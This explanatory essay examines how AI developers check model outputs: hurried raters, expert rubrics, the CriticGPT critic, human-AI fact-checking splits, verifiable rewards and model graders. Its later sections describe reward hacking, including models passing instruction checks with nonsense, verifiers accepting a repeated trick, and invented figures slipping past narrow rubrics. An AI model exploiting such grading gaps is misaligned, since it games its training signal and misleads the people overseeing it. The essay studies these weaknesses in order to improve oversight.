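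*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) has participants use a coding agent to write a function, and varies whether the function has no defect, a blatant defect that the supplied checks expose, or a silent one that passes them. Participants can run the code with their own inputs, and they move on once the checks pass and they are satisfied. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, in which participants were confident while missing silent defects. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a particular fault.

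More time might not have helped those people, because they may have stopped when they felt sure. People have to suspect a problem before they spend ten minutes looking for it. A short budget makes this worse by giving raters a reason not to follow up a suspicion.

On the other hand, noticing a problem doesn't require a majority. If a model behaves the same way in many conversations, and each rater has an independent 5% chance of spotting it, the chance that at least one of 100 raters does so is

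1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

Many hurried raters could therefore be quite good at discovering bad behaviour, provided they can report it and somebody reads the reports. A simple vote would lose this advantage, because the 95 raters who miss a fault would outvote the five who spot it.

The reports would also contain false alarms. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 outputs have a hidden fault, and raters flag 5% of those and 2% of the rest. The developer receives five real warnings and 198 false ones. If each warning takes an hour to check properly, finding one real fault takes about 41 hours on average.

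## What do developers do when checking takes longer than the budget?

Developers can pay experts for longer checks, have experts write a rubric that an AI model applies, give raters an AI assistant, or replace the rater's judgment with an automatic one. Paying for longer checks is the most direct solution, but it costs too much for millions of responses. The cheaper methods leave some errors that nobody looks for, such as a false claim that the rubric doesn't mention.

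### Paying experts for hours of work

*You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, reports that training on graded chatbot answers had produced models that sounded smart but weren't reliable enough to be useful. Software was the exception, because a computer could test whether code worked. Financial analysis and advertising copy had no similar test, so AI companies began paying many professionals to write down what good work looks like.

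Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Its website lists an average rate of $86 an hour and total pay of about $2 million a day, according to *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* (Angelo, 2026). If both figures are right, Mercor buys roughly 23,000 hours of work a day. Some contractors work 10 hours a week and others 40 or more. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that pay in this market can reach $150 an hour or more.

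GDPval's graders took 109 minutes to compare two pieces of work on a new task, which would cost $156 at $86 an hour. At $156 each, Meta's 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2 would have cost about $220 million, before the vendor's fee. Developers therefore have to choose which items experts check.

Experts with hours per task can still be short of time. On one Mercor project, workers spent several hours per task writing a prompt, an ideal answer and a checklist for judging other answers. A retail expert on another project had to invent data dashboard requests that a model would get wrong. The target time per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. Nearly all of the more than 30 workers Dzieza interviewed said that projects became more demanding while the time allowed and the pay shrank.

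People in the industry gave Dzieza a plausible reason for the cuts. Labs often change their instructions after seeing how a batch of data affects the model. If the change makes a vendor's quote too low, the vendor either cuts pay or tries to make people work faster.

Some workers hid the extra time. Chris, who had lost television work to ChatGPT, turned off the tracking software while reading instructions and kept working unpaid after reaching the target. Like skipping long tasks, this makes the work look faster in the vendor's records than it is. The retail expert also turned off the tracker, and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot for prompts that they couldn't answer, so chatbots did some of the work that the client was paying a human expert to do.

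These accounts come from workers, most of them under pseudonyms, and may not be typical. Mercor told Dzieza that many complaints came from people who expected project work to be a full-time job. That may explain complaints about sudden pauses, but it doesn't explain a target that fell by more than half.

Better models also slow down some expert work. One linguist used to submit three or four rubrics a week, but by late 2025 was lucky to submit one, because the models could answer almost every question the linguist came up with. Most of the extra time went into finding a suitable question rather than checking more thoroughly.

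### Writing one rubric for many responses

An expert can write a rubric for a prompt once, and an AI model can then use it to score any number of responses. For the question about cooked rice, the rubric might require a response to give the storage time in the official guideline and to say that the rice should cool quickly. The model judges whether each response meets each criterion.

The human time per response is

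seconds spent on the rubric / number of responses scored.

If an expert spends three hours on a rubric and the model scores 1,000 responses with it, the expert spends about 11 seconds per response (10,800 seconds / 1,000). Three hours is an assumption, but it is close to the retail expert's final target.

| Responses scored with one rubric | Human time per response |
|---|---|
| 10 | 18 minutes |
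| 100 | 1.8 minutes |
| 1,000 | 11 seconds |
| 10,000 | 1 second |

A developer that tests ten models once on a prompt gets only ten responses, so the saving is modest. Training uses the rubric far more, because the model answers the same prompt repeatedly. At 16 responses per round, training would reach 1,000 responses in 63 rounds.

The expert doesn't spend those 11 seconds looking at the response, and may never see it. The score's quality depends on whether the expert anticipated what the response would get wrong and whether the model applies the criteria correctly.

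*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts at the data vendor Surge AI read several models' responses and restate what the user wants before writing any rubric criteria. For example, if someone asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish, a rubric based on too literal a reading of the request would reward a list of beginner's vocabulary.

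The expert then tests each criterion on the model judge. They grade a reference response by hand and check whether the judge gives the same verdict. Then they edit the response so that the correct verdict changes, and check whether the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge marked "his heart" as a violation, so the expert had to specify that only repeated stressed consonant sounds counted. A second expert reviews the work, and a senior reviewer settles disagreements.

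The training set has 1,000 prompts with a median of 19 criteria each, so a budget of three hours per prompt would leave only about nine and a half minutes to write and test each criterion. Testing is worth the time because small errors add up. If the judge is wrong about 2% of criteria, independently, it will make at least one mistake on 32% of responses with 19 criteria. Mehta and colleagues warn that training is efficient at finding and exploiting such mistakes.

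Training with their rubrics helped a small model meet 15.5 percentage points more of the criteria on prompts it hadn't seen. That brought it within half a point of a model about 60 times its size that hadn't had this training. Surge AI sells expert data, so it has an interest in this result. The small model also improved by 8.4 and 10.1 points on two outside benchmarks, which is stronger evidence, although those benchmarks use rubrics too.

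A rubric can't easily cover every false claim a response might contain. Epoch AI's *apex agents* describes a benchmark of professional tasks that would each take a person an estimated 1.8 hours, but each task's rubric has only about four pass/fail criteria. If those criteria check four figures in a spreadsheet, an AI agent can invent a fifth figure and still pass. A person checking the whole spreadsheet might catch the invented figure, but would need more than five minutes.

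Developers can also save the expert's three hours by having a model write the rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used OpenAI models to turn reference answers in medicine and science into rubrics of 7 to 20 items. If a reference answer gives the wrong dose, the rubric will probably reward it, so someone still has to check the reference answers.

Even a good rubric can become outdated when a model starts giving different kinds of responses. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) proposes that experts first grade a sample of outputs. The researchers turn those grades into weighted criteria and use the criteria for training only if the scores they produce match the experts' preferences. Experts then grade new samples periodically to check whether the rubric still works. If they spend half an hour regrading each of 10 responses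 out of 1,000, that adds an average of 18 seconds per response across the 1,000, more than writing the rubric did.

People also still apply rubrics by hand. In the job listing *JSON-fluent & Rubrics Expert*, Mercor asks for graders who can work 20 to 40 hours a week without AI tools and return tasks within 12 to 24 hours. That turnaround includes any time a task spends waiting.

### Giving raters an AI critic

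An AI critic reads a response and lists possible faults for the rater to confirm or reject. This helps most when a fault is hard to find but easy to confirm. At OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues tested a code critic called CriticGPT (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). In one example, a function was supposed to open only files in the folder "/safedir", and ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name could pass the check. A rater can confirm this in a minute by trying "/safedir2", but might not have thought of it alone.

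To train its critic model, CriticGPT, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe them. The contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained the model on their rankings.

Contractors without AI help took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique of one answer. They came from the same pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and had a median of five years' experience with Python. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did, but it also reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough critiques than those working alone. They raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT but more than contractors working alone.

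A critic saves time only if checking its comments takes less time than searching for faults. CriticGPT usually made about four comments. If each takes five minutes to check, the rater needs 20 minutes, which is much less than 50 minutes but four times a five-minute budget. That doesn't include time to look for faults the critic missed. Contractors often kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own, so many may have treated its list as nearly complete.

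McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, they asked contractors to recheck the answer, and in 24% of cases the contractors decided that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second rater marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree. The comparison probably overstates the critic's advantage, because the critic selected answers that looked suspicious. Some contractors may also have accepted problems that weren't real.

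Later research at Google DeepMind tested whether people check an AI assistant's work or just accept it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses. An AI fact-checker that searched the web judged the sentences correctly 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people working alone.

The researchers let the AI judge the sentences it was confident about and gave people the 280 it was least sure of. People did better than the AI on those, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Also showing people the AI's search results and quotes from its sources raised it to 91.3%. Showing them the AI's reasoning and verdict made them less accurate when the verdict was wrong, much as ChatGPT's explanations misled the participants in Si and colleagues' study.

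This division of work can save a lot of time. Unassisted raters judged 25.2 sentences an hour in the first experiment, so one person would need 76 hours to judge all 1,918. Raters with search results and quotes judged 14.8 an hour on sentences that were difficult for the AI. At that pace, 280 sentences would take 19 hours. These sentences were harder, so the slower pace doesn't show that the assistant wasted time.

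But most of the remaining errors are in the sentences that people no longer see. The published accuracies imply that the AI was wrong about roughly 125 of the 1,638 sentences it handled alone, while the assisted raters were wrong about roughly 43 of their 280. Giving raters more time would therefore not have prevented three-quarters of the errors.

In a later round, when raters had more practice, unassisted raters were right 82.7% of the time. Search results and quotes no longer helped significantly, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. Jain and colleagues attribute the unassisted raters' improvement to practice, but extra time may also have helped. Assisted and unassisted raters together averaged 13 judgments an hour in that round, about half the original pace.

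Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found less benefit when they tried similar methods on a wider range of problems. Dividing the work according to the AI's confidence raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over the AI, GPT-5-mini, working alone. GPT-5-mini was often just as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to which questions needed a person.

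On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, people working alone answered 28.4% correctly, and people who saw its two most likely answers with explanations answered 38.3% correctly. The AI alone scored 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people accepting correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI was right, but showed no significant improvement when it was wrong.

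Xu and colleagues also split questions into smaller parts and asked people for help only with the parts the AI was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long passages, where a rater might otherwise have to read for 20 minutes. It made no difference on tests of whether someone was deceptive, perhaps because deception is hard to see in a single part of a conversation.

### Replacing the rater

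For some tasks, developers can replace the rater with a program. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which Lambert describes as the newest type of post-training, the program grades the model's attempts by comparing them with known answers, running tests or checking formal proofs.

Checking outputs with a program removes the rater's time limit, but someone has to make sure the program rewards the right thing. One widely used benchmark has 25 kinds of instructions that a program can check, such as word counts and forbidden characters. Mehta and colleagues point out that a model told to avoid commas and the letter "c" can pass by writing nonsense. Tests for code and formal theorems have the same weakness when they leave out part of what the user wanted.

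A small marking error matters much more on hard problems. Suppose a program accepts every correct answer but also 1% of wrong ones, and a model makes 1,000 attempts:

| Model's success rate | Correct answers rewarded | Wrong answers rewarded | Share of rewards that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| 5% | 50 | 9.5 | 16% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 10 | 67% |

On the hardest problem, two-thirds of the rewards go to wrong answers. If those answers all get past the program with the same trick, training will teach the model that trick. A developer who tests the program only on easy problems could miss this flaw.

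When no program can mark an answer, developers can use another AI model to do it. OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, released in April 2026, uses a model to grade responses to 525 real conversations with clinicians against rubrics written by physicians. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* explains that a response loses 2.94 points for every 1,000 characters above 2,000 and gains points at the same rate if it is shorter. The adjustment is reasonable because longer responses have more chances to meet a criterion, but it can also penalise a response that needed the extra space.

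Model graders can be better than hurried people. GPT-5-mini beat the majority vote of Xu and colleagues' human participants on eight of nine question sets, including two of the three about deception. Those participants came from an online research marketplace and weren't specialists, but many commercial raters are generalists too. When a generalist would have five minutes to judge an output, using a good model instead may well reduce errors.

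An automatic grader may make the same mistakes as the model it grades. If both have learned the same false claim about a drug, the grader will approve responses that repeat it. Collecting more automatic judgments won't help, just as adding human raters doesn't help when they all miss the same error.

Developers can use some of the time they save to have people check a random sample thoroughly, including responses the grader scored with high confidence. Checking 200 responses for an hour each takes 200 hours. If people's judgments differ from the grader's on 20 of them, the grader's error rate is probably between 6% and 14%. A sample this size can show whether the grader is broadly reliable, but it has only an 18% chance of including a trick that appears in one response in 1,000.
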